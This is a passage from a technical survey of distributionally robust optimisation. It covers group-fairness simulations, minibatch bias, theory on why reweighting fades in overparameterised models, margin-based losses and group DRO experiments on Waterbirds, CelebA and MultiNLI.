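They also prove that if every group's loss stays low enough in one round, no group's share falls below the minimum in the next. Keeping the robust risk low in every round therefore protects all groups over time, though they concede that the required level is hard to verify in practice.

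Their simulation has two groups of points in a plane. One straight boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone is only 50% accurate on the other. Each group gains 1,000 new users per round and loses existing users in proportion to its error rate. At a constant error rate $e$, a group's size settles at $1000/e$, or 2,000 users if half of the predictions are wrong. A group with no errors keeps growing by 1,000 users per round, so the badly served group's share tends towards zero.

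In most of the ten runs, ERM's accuracy on the minority group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, while the robust classifier's stayed at about 80%. In a separate test with different group sizes, the robust classifier was 75% accurate on the minority even when it made up 1% of the data.

For the simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues fixed the dual threshold $\eta$ at 0.95, the value that matched a minimum share of 20%. With the logistic loss, training then uses only the examples that the classifier gets wrong by a margin of more than 0.46. This can work well in the simulation because the labels contain no noise.

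In a second study, Hashimoto and colleagues tested text prediction with human users. They trained simple models that predict the next word from the previous one, using 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. They built ten systems, one with ERM and one with DRO for each of five mixtures of the two dialects. A thousand participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it.

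The researchers entered these answers into the user model instead of running a live service for many rounds. DRO raised the simulated minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered both for the majority. Minority users became more satisfied than majority users, which would not be expected from a smaller gap in the training loss. Participants' comments suggest that they valued correct suggestions for slang more than for common words. The participants stood in for speakers of a dialect, so the study is only indirect evidence of how those speakers would respond.

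Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-loss examples created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the groups it implicitly protects may differ from those that have faced discrimination.

### Tests of uniform performance

Duchi and Namkoong tested fixed balls more widely in their later work on uniform performance. Their first simulation uses a radius of 0.5 and trains linear classifiers on 100 examples, 10% of which have flipped labels. They then gradually rotate the rule that generates the labels and measure the hinge loss on new data. ERM has the lowest average loss without rotation, and the classifier trained with the most conservative ball has the lowest under large rotations. Part of this advantage could come from less confident predictions, since a classifier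 with all coefficients at zero has a hinge loss of 1 at every rotation. The simulation shows that the method can limit losses under large rotations, but not that it finds a better decision boundary.

They also propose two ways to choose the radius without group labels. The first sorts the training data by outcome into five equal groups and holds out a fifth of each. The user then picks the radius and divergence with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second uses a small additional dataset from a population on which the model does worse than average.

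In regression simulations with 1,000 examples, the first rule lowered the loss on a 10% minority and barely raised the average loss. The second rule used 100 additional observations from an intermediate group, and the model it chose also performed well on a more extreme group that never appeared in training. In that simulation, the regression coefficients changed gradually between the groups, so protecting against high loss on the intermediate group also helped on the extreme one.

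The first experiment with real data replaces between 0% and 10% of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST with typed digits. A small neural network turns each image into 4,509 features, and robust or ordinary training then fits a linear classifier to them. Duchi and Namkoong tried several radii and reported the following errors on typed digits for ERM and for a radius of 50.

| Typed share of training data | All typed digits: ERM | Radius 50 | Typed 9s: ERM | Radius 50 |
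|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A radius of 50 is just enough to put all the weight on any 1% of the data, yet the error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points and stayed below 1%. With these features, one linear classifier can apparently handle both kinds of digits, so giving more weight to one kind does little harm to accuracy on the other. Hu and colleagues' linear classifier made far more errors on handwritten digits, and using the unstructured ball increased them. The gains in the new experiment were also uneven. When the training data included no typed digits, for example, the error on typed 6s rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

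A regression on 2,118 US communities predicted violent crime from 122 attributes under absolute loss. As the radius rose from 0.001 to 10, the largest errors fell and the median error rose slowly. Regressions with lasso, ridge and elastic net penalties had similar or slightly lower median errors but much larger errors in the tail. Neither this experiment nor the digit experiment added artificial outliers or label noise.

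In the last test, Duchi and Namkoong classified photographs of dogs into 120 breeds, with a separate linear classifier for each breed. They counted a prediction as correct if the true breed had one of the five highest scores. The robust method raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, and average accuracy from 28% to 38%. Performance on the breeds that were hardest for ERM improved up to a radius of 10 and then declined. Duchi and Namkoong attribute the decline to over-conservatism.

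Class imbalance may explain both the gain and the decline. Each classifier has 100 positive examples among 12,000, or 0.8%. With a ball of radius 10, these examples can receive up to 41% of the weight, which nearly balances the two classes, and above a radius of about 15 they can receive more than half. The experiment therefore can't separate protection against distribution shift from the benefit of balancing the classes. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that regularisation explains part of the higher average accuracy.

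### Larger datasets and the bias of minibatches

These experiments used the whole training set to calculate the worst-case weights, which takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. Ordinary training instead computes gradients on minibatches (small random samples of the data) and averages them over many steps. The average minibatch gradient equals the gradient on the full dataset for ERM, but generally not for a divergence ball.

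The worst case over a minibatch can only reweight the examples in that batch. With the five losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 and a radius of 1, the full robust risk is 4.94. Averaged over random batches drawn with replacement, the robust risk is 2.00 for batches of one example, 3.04 for two and 3.73 for three. A single example can only have weight 1, so training with batches of one is ERM whatever the radius.

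The dual form explains why the error is always in this direction. The robust risk is a minimum over $\lambda$ and $\eta$. Each batch has its own minimising values, so the average of the batch minima can't exceed the minimum for the full data. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound the difference for batches of $m$ examples and losses between 0 and $M$. For a chi-squared ball, it is at most of order

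$$M\sqrt{\frac{(1+r)\log m}{m}},$$

so a larger radius requires larger batches. If one fixes $\lambda$ and penalises the divergence instead of limiting it, the difference is at most of order $M^2/(\lambda m)$, which shrinks faster as the batch grows.

In Levy and colleagues' experiments, most batch sizes above 10 introduced little bias, except with the chi-squared ball on digits. Batches of 50 to 5,000 examples got within 2% of the lowest training objective with 9 to 16 times less computation than the full dataset on digits, and 27 to 36 times less on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested an estimator that combines batches of different sizes to remove most of the bias, but its gradients were noisier and training was slower.

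These experiments used linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks. They used fixed amounts of robustness, tuned to improve on ERM for the hardest group, so the tuning relied on group information even though the training did not. They included no added outliers or label noise.

The digit experiment repeated the earlier one with 600 typed digits added to the 60,000 handwritten ones. Compared with ERM with a tuned L2 penalty, DRO lowered the loss on the worst group by 17.5% to 27%, but improved its accuracy only slightly. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, DRO lowered the loss by 5% to 10% and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. But the average loss rose by up to 10%, and average accuracy fell by about one point. Levy and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when the quality of the predicted probabilities matters. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding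 that a lower worst-case surrogate loss need not mean fewer errors.

John Duchi is an author of both papers on the digit experiment, so the repeat was not an independent replication. Duchi or Namkoong is also an author of each of the other studies described above. The independent test by Hu and colleagues was less favourable. The difference may come from the tasks and radii rather than the researchers, and independent tests on the same data would help to settle this.

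### Tabular data in 2025 and 2026

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) compares several DRO methods and an ordinary optimiser on 14 tabular datasets, chosen for features such as distribution shift, class imbalance or heavy-tailed outcomes. The method it proposes performed best on most of them. The paper compares training methods on a neural network, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of the radius in smaller models.

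*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) uses a setup closer to the earlier experiments with fixed features. It starts from TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions for new rows of a table by comparing them with labelled ones. In a simulation where two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was only about 31% on the worst group.

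To improve performance on the worst group, Kim and colleagues train only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model), which control how much each labelled row contributes to a prediction. One version of their method estimates groups by clustering the data and applies group DRO to them. For minority rows in the simulation, the median weight on labelled rows from their own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56.

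The method's ambiguity set contains every mixture of the estimated groups, so there is no divergence radius to choose. Across five real datasets, its average worst-group accuracy was higher than that of the other robust methods tested that did not use true group labels. This supports Hu and colleagues' case for restricting the worst case to groups, and suggests that estimated groups can sometimes replace labelled ones.

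## Theory of overparameterised models: why reweighting stops mattering

Once a model fits every training example with zero loss, a divergence ball no longer affects the training objective, because a weighted average of zeros is zero under any weights. Many different models may fit the data this way, and they all have the same objective value. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that for linear models and very wide networks, long training with squared loss reaches the same or nearly the same model with or without reweighting.

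### The objective at zero loss

If all losses are zero, their standard deviation $s$ is zero too, so the penalty $\sqrt{2r}\,s$ vanishes at every radius. A more general bound holds for any divergence ball around the sample. The relative weight of an example is at most $n$, so for non-negative losses

$$\bar\ell\;\le\;\text{robust risk}\;\le\; n\,\bar\ell.$$

The robust risk is therefore zero exactly when the average loss is zero. If a model can reach zero loss, DRO and ERM have the same set of minimisers. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) credit a result of this kind for convex losses to Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014).

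In the earlier estimation problem, with observations 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, no single estimate can fit every observation exactly. But if each observation came with different inputs, an overparameterised model could predict 0 for the first four and 10 for the fifth. There would then be no trade-off between fitting the zeros and fitting the 10 for the radius to affect.

With a ball of fixed radius, the worst-case weights can stay very unequal until the end of training, even as the losses fall. Under chi-squared, the weight of an example depends on $(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s$, which stays the same if all losses halve. If we fix the multiplier $\lambda$ instead of the radius, the weights approach one as the losses fall. Unequal weights could in principle lead training to a different zero-loss model, so we also need to know the training method's implicit bias, meaning which of these models it tends to reach.

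### Two points with targets 0 and 3

Suppose a linear model has one feature, which equals 1 at two training points whose targets are 0 and 3. The model must predict the same number for both. If $q$ is the share of the weight on the second point, weighted least squares predicts $3q$, which is 1.5 with equal weights and 2.7 with 90% of the weight on the second point.

Now give each point a feature of its own in addition to the shared one, so that their inputs are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. The model has three coefficients and can fit both targets. Each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by

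$$-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\text{prediction}_i-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i$ the share of the weight on point $i$. The weights affect the size of each term, but the change is always a combination of the two input vectors. Starting from zero, the coefficients therefore always have the form

$$a\,(1,1,0)+b\,(1,0,1)=(a+b,\;a,\;b).$$

Fitting the targets requires $2a+b=0$ and $a+2b=3$. The only solution is $a=-1$ and $b=2$, which gives the coefficients $(1,-1,2)$. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches this solution under every fixed positive weighting, so the prediction at a new input $(1,0,0)$ is always 1.

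The coefficients $(t,-t,3-t)$ fit the data for every $t$ and predict $t$ at the new input. Gradient descent from zero selects $t=1$, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If it starts from $(2,0,0)$ instead, it ends at $(5/3,-5/3,4/3)$, which predicts about 1.67, again regardless of the weights.

### Generalised reweighting

Zhai and colleagues extend this argument to a class of methods they call generalised reweighting. At each step $t$, such a method chooses non-negative weights $q_1^{(t)},\dots,q_n^{(t)}$ that sum to one and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights may be constant, as in ERM and importance weighting, which weights examples to match their frequency in use. They may also depend on the current losses. DRO over a chi-squared or KL ball and group DRO belong to this class.

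Their theorem for linear models assumes squared loss and linearly independent training inputs, which requires at least as many coefficients as examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the coefficients converge to a limit that depends on the data and the starting point but not on the weights. The proof is the same as for two points. The total change in the coefficients is a linear combination of the inputs, and only one such combination fits all the targets.

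Zhai and colleagues prove that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small and each weight converges to a positive number. The condition on the weights may fail for a large chi-squared ball, which gives zero weight to the examples with the lowest losses, and those examples may keep changing. For such a ball, we have to check directly that the training loss goes to zero. If it does, the limit is the same as for ERM.

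An experiment tested the theorem on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, using a linear model with 784 coefficients trained with ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. The training loss went to zero under all three methods, and so did the differences between their fitted coefficients. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it is too small to show anything about test performance.

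By the theorem, reweighting leaves the final model unchanged, so the reweighted model does as well or as badly on rare groups as the ERM model. If ERM does badly on them, Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data, starting from a better pretrained model, or changing the loss.

### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but a very wide one can fit the data while each parameter moves only slightly from its initial value. Its output then stays close to the linear approximation

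$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f_0(x)+\big\langle\theta-\theta_0,\;\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\big\rangle,$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the initial parameters and $f_0$ is the initial network. This is a linear model whose features are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$, so the previous theorem applies to it if these gradients are linearly independent across the training examples.

The hardest step is showing that the network stays close to the approximation throughout training, even while the sample weights change. Zhai and colleagues found flaws in an earlier proof of this kind and repaired it by setting the output layer's parameters to zero at the start of training. Their theorem assumes squared loss, a small learning rate, a smooth activation function, and sample weights that converge to positive limits. As the layer width $D$ grows, the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network after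 long training differ by at most order $D^{-1/4}$ at any test input of bounded norm.

At this rate, halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide. Zhai and colleagues note that they can prove a rate close to $D^{-1/2}$, which would require about four times the width. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to calculate how wide a particular network has to be.

### Classification and the maximum margin

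In classification, the logistic loss is never zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its coefficients reduces the loss further, so training makes them grow without limit. The decision boundary depends only on the direction of the coefficient vector. Under ERM, this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the unit-length vector that maximises the smallest margin $y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$.

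Wang and colleagues explain that weights don't change this limit because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and duplicates don't change the smallest margin. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that change during training, provided that each weight converges to a positive number and the inputs are linearly independent.

The bound on the robust risk gives a similar result for divergence balls, even if some weights are zero. For a large margin $m$ the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, so multiplying the loss by $n$ has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln n$, or 6.9 for 1,000 examples. If we minimise the robust risk over coefficient vectors of length at most $L$, the smallest margin divided by $L$ falls short of the best possible value by at most about $(\ln n)/L$. As $L$ grows, the solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier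 at every radius.

Convergence to this limit can be extremely slow. Suppose a score $\theta x+b$ is trained by gradient descent from $\theta=b=0$ with the exponential loss on two examples, a positive one at $x=1$ with weight 1 and a negative one at $x=-1$ with weight 100. The boundary starts close to the positive example and moves back towards the midpoint, $x=0$, where it would always lie if the weights were equal.

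| Training time (steps × learning rate) | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 500 million | 0.10 |

So the weights are irrelevant only in a limit that practical training may never approach. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, make the same criticism of explanations based on implicit bias, because convergence to the maximum margin is exponentially slow even in linear models. With squared loss, however, the error in the two-point example shrinks exponentially with training time.

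### How much regularisation it takes

An L2 penalty on the distance from the initial parameters can make the weights matter again, because the model no longer fits the data exactly. In the two-point regression with three coefficients, suppose we minimise the weighted average of half the squared errors plus $\tfrac\mu2\|\theta\|^2$. The table shows the prediction at $(1,0,0)$ under two weightings, and the largest training error across both solutions.

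| Penalty $\mu$ | Prediction, equal weights | Prediction, 90% on the second point | Largest training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.60 |

The weights make a substantial difference only when regularisation makes the model fit the training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues prove this for very wide networks with squared loss. If the regularised model's training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus the error from finite width. In the six-image experiment, all three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, they reached different solutions and the training loss stayed above zero.

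For the logistic loss, they compare the regularised network with the maximum-margin version of its linear approximation. If the training loss is below $\varepsilon$, the two predict the same class wherever the maximum-margin model's score exceeds a threshold proportional to $(-\ln 2\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers this threshold by only about 45%.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that regularisation must significantly lower training performance to help. Their theorems measure training performance by the loss, and accuracy can stay high as regularisation raises the loss. A classifier with a margin of 1 on every training example has perfect training accuracy but a logistic loss of 0.31, which is far too high for the theorem to guarantee that the classifier is close to the maximum-margin model. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show that reweighting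 has had no effect.

### Why the maximum margin can fail rare classes

*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) explains how the maximum-margin classifier can do badly on small classes. In the model, each class has a Gaussian distribution in a very high dimension $d$, and the class means are perpendicular. The noise in different examples is almost perpendicular too, so training has to fit each example nearly independently. All examples therefore influence the classifier, and a larger class contributes more noise.

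For two classes with $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, equal signal strength $S$ and no intercept, their approximation reduces in high dimensions to an error on class $i$ of

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{N_i\,S}{\sqrt{N_1+N_2}}\right).$$

With $S=1$ and ten examples in each class, the error on each class is 1.3%. If we add 90 examples to one class, its error becomes negligible, but the error on the other class rises to 17%. The extra data add noise to the classifier but no information about the small class.

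A remedy is to require a larger margin on the small class. If class $i$ must have margin $\delta_i$, each of its examples gets a coefficient proportional to $\delta_i$, and the error becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta_iN_i\,S}{\sqrt{\delta_1^2N_1+\delta_2^2N_2}}\right).$$

Requiring ten times the margin on the small class lowers its error from 17% to 0.13% in this example. The error on the large class is then also 0.13%. Reweighting the logistic loss cannot have this effect in the limit of long training, because the weights don't affect the final margins.

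### Losses that change the margins

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, propose a loss that sets the ratio of the margins directly. For an example with label $y$ and score $f$, it is

$$\omega_y\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\iota_y}e^{-\Delta_y\,y f}\big),$$

where $\omega_y$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_y$ an additive adjustment and $\Delta_y$ a multiplicative one. They prove that for linearly separable data, $\omega_y$ and $\iota_y$ have no effect on the final direction of a linear classifier. The multiplicative terms do, and the margins of the two classes end up inversely proportional to $\Delta_y$. A smaller $\Delta_y$ for the rare class thus gives it a larger margin.

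Early in training, the multiplicative terms have the opposite effect. When all scores are zero, the gradient is the same as with a weight of $\Delta_y$, so a small $\Delta_y$ slows learning on the class it is meant to protect. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the two adjustments, using the additive one to speed up the early steps. In a version for named groups, the terms depend on group as well as class, which requires group labels for the training data, as group DRO does.

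The exact form of the loss matters. Mor and Carmon find that a multi-class loss with multiplicative terms can perform arbitrarily badly in some problems and may even fail to fit separable data. Rescaling the differences between class scores avoids this failure to fit, as does training normally and adjusting the intercepts afterwards. Which method works better depends on the problem. Carefully tuned intercepts work better if all classes have equally strong signals or if larger classes have stronger ones, but rescaling may work better in other cases.

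Wang and colleagues keep ordinary weights and change the tail of the loss instead. For margins above a chosen point, their loss falls like $1/m^\alpha$ instead of $e^{-m}$. On separable data, gradient descent for a linear classifier then converges to the direction that minimises

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{(y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle)^\alpha}$$

among directions that classify every example correctly. The weights $w_i$ are still present in this limit. Multiplying an exponential loss by 100 is equivalent to subtracting 4.6 from the margin, which hardly matters once the margin is large. Under the polynomial loss with $\alpha=1$, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, however large it is.

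In the example with points at 1 and −1, the limit with $\alpha=1$ makes the ratio of the margins equal to the cube root of the ratio of the weights. A weight of 100 gives a margin ratio of 4.6, and the boundary stays at 0.65 instead of drifting back to 0. The cube root also explains why, when one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, they recommend a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class rather than the usual $\tau$. When $\tau=10$, the weight is about 1,000, which produces the tenfold margin from the earlier calculation.

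For a high-dimensional model with two clusters, Wang and colleagues prove that this weighting brings the test error to zero as the dimension and sample size grow, if the signal is strong enough. Under severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier's error on a balanced test set stays above one eighth. In their experiments with networks trained past perfect training accuracy, weights helped with the polynomial loss but had little effect with cross-entropy.

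A ball of fixed radius should also continue to affect which direction of the coefficient vector $\theta$ is best when the loss has a polynomial tail, because at large margins, lengthening $\theta$ multiplies all losses, and therefore the robust risk, by the same factor. This argument applies to minimisers of the robust risk under a limit on the length of $\theta$. It doesn't prove that gradient descent with constantly changing weights reaches the same direction.

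### Early stopping

The weights affect the path to the final solution even where they don't affect the solution itself. The table shows the prediction at $(1,0,0)$ as the two-point regression with three coefficients is trained from zero with a small learning rate.

| Training time (steps × learning rate) | Equal weights | 90% on the second point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
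| 5 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who stops at time 2 gets clearly different models from the two weightings. By time 50 the difference has disappeared.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyse such paths in a model outside the wide-network limit. They write the network's outputs as a product $WH$, where $H$ contains a freely trainable feature vector for each example and $W$ contains the classifier's weights. Both factors are trained, so the model is not linear in its parameters and its features can move far from their starting values. The loss is squared error, and half the classes have $k$ times as many examples as the other half.

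Under ERM with a very small initialisation, the model learns the differences between large classes first, then the difference between large and small classes, and finally the differences between small classes. The last step takes $\sqrt k$ times as long as the first, or ten times as long when $k=100$. If the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the slowest step takes at most $\sqrt2$ times as long as the fastest, whatever the imbalance. The model ends with the same outputs on the training data with or without the weights.

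They observed the same order in a small convolutional network trained on four digit classes, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Under ERM, the network distinguished the large classes by step 40 but the small ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. Test accuracy on the small classes also improved much earlier.

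The theory treats each training example's features as free variables, so it has no test inputs. It therefore explains which classes the model learns first but not how well the model generalises. It also gives each class a fixed weight, whereas the weights from a divergence ball change with the losses. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list other loss functions and behaviour on test data as future work.

### Retraining only the last layer

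Last-layer retraining keeps a network's features fixed and fits a new linear classifier to them, so the trainable model is small even when the network is large. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies this method when the number of features $d$ is smaller than the number of examples $n$ but not negligible compared with it.

Weights still work in this setting, but they should be larger than usual. Let the rare class have share $p<\tfrac12$. For squared loss and Gaussian classes, the relative weight that gives both classes the same test error is

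$$\frac{1-p}{p}+\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}-1\Big)\frac{d/n}{2p-d/n}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the formula raises the weight from 4 to 7. A chi-squared ball would need a radius of 0.60 to allow a weight of 7, compared with 0.28 for a weight of 4.

When $d/n$ reaches $2p$, or 0.4 in this example, the weight needed to equalise the errors becomes infinite. Beyond this point no weight can equalise them, even though the model still has fewer coefficients than examples and cannot yet interpolate the data. In image classification experiments with retrained last layers, Stromberg and colleagues found that the best weight rose with $d/n$, as the theory predicts.

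### When extra parameters help under a shift

The failure of reweighting does not mean that larger models are always less robust. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a shift that adds a random displacement to every input. The displacement is independent of the original input, and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a model that predicts weight from height might be used in a country where people are taller.

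Their model passes the inputs through far more random ReLU features than there are training examples, and fits the training data exactly. Under their conditions, the excess loss on the training distribution goes to zero as the sample grows, but under the shift it stays at a constant level that falls as features are added. The model fits the noise in each training example using directions in feature space that hardly overlap with those of other inputs. The shift increases the effect of this noise on new predictions, and adding features reduces the overlap again. Averaging several independently trained models has a similar effect.

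Hao and colleagues contrast this result with earlier theories in which larger models rely more on spurious features, which predict the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. Both can hold because this result concerns displaced inputs, whereas the earlier theories concern changes in the shares of different groups. Displacing the inputs takes the distribution outside every chi-squared or KL ball around the sample. If a spurious feature is common in one group and rare in another, changing the groups' shares is enough to raise the error of a model that relies on it.

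### Assumptions that real networks break

The wide-network theorem assumes that the features $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ hardly change during training. Real networks can change their features considerably, so the example weights used early in training might influence which features the network learns. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to such networks. Their smoothness condition also excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero, and they assume an output layer initialised to zero, which few practitioners use.

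Training to practically zero loss is an equally important assumption. Early stopping, strong weight decay, data augmentation and noisy labels can all keep some losses above zero. So can seeing examples only once, as a large language model may with much of its text. Where losses remain unequal, the variance penalty stays positive and reweighting can still change the solution. Having more parameters than examples therefore does not guarantee that reweighting stops mattering, and the final training losses are a better guide than the parameter count.

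## Experiments with neural networks: groups, regularisation and outliers

A neural network that fits every training example usually gains little test accuracy from a robust objective. But with a strong penalty or early stopping, group DRO can raise accuracy on rare groups by tens of percentage points. Divergence balls that don't use group labels give smaller gains and make training less stable, partly because they put high weights on outliers such as mislabelled examples.

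### How the effect of weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, used 10,000 small photographs to train networks to tell cats from dogs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) they had no clear effect.

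The networks also largely agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly uneven because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes some random variation.

The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. But with extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, and people normally train BERT on a new task for only three or four. Weights can therefore still matter in a training run of ordinary length.

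An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the penalty keeps the parameters from growing so large that the examples nearest the boundary dominate the loss. They consider it an unsatisfactory remedy because the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no principled way to choose that strength. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, but they could not establish why. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades, in line with the theorems on reweighting described earlier.

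### Group DRO: three datasets and an algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested whether a robust objective could do better than fixed weights. Their version of group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, so there is no radius to choose.

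In each dataset, a misleading clue predicts the label for most but not all examples. Each group is one combination of label and clue.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background of the photograph | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
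| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentence pairs with entailment and negation |

A chi-squared ball would need a radius of 42 on Waterbirds, 58 on CelebA and 67 on MultiNLI to include a distribution made up entirely of the smallest group. On Waterbirds, such a ball would also include distributions made up entirely of any other 56 images, which group DRO rules out.

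The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At every step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it, and updates the group's weight and the model:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Between the two updates, the algorithm rescales the group weights so that they sum to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and keep average losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta_q=0.01$, the harder group has 73% of the weight after 100 draws from each group, and its share keeps rising while its average loss stays higher.

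An earlier algorithm trained on the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found was sometimes unstable. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between their method's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, but the method worked well on them and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

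### Results with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. The table shows accuracy in per cent with standard training, with a much stronger L2 penalty, and with early stopping.

| Training | Dataset | Average test: ERM | Group DRO | Worst-group training: ERM | Group DRO | Worst-group test: ERM | Group DRO |
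|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
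| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods fit almost every training example, including those in the rarest groups. The low worst-group test accuracy therefore comes from poor generalisation, which doesn't show up in the training loss that the robust objective uses. Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds, so fitting the training data perfectly does not always make the two methods equivalent in a real network. On CelebA it brought no improvement, and on MultiNLI almost none, though Sagawa and colleagues describe it as bringing no improvement under standard training in general.

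The next table separates the effects of regularisation and the robust objective. It gives the change in worst-group test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ERM under standard training.

| Dataset and regularisation | Regularisation alone | Group DRO alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | −38.7 | +16.9 | +24.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | −53.3 | +16.9 | +26.0 |
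| CelebA, strong penalty | −3.3 | 0.0 | +45.6 |
| CelebA, early stopping | −16.1 | 0.0 | +47.2 |
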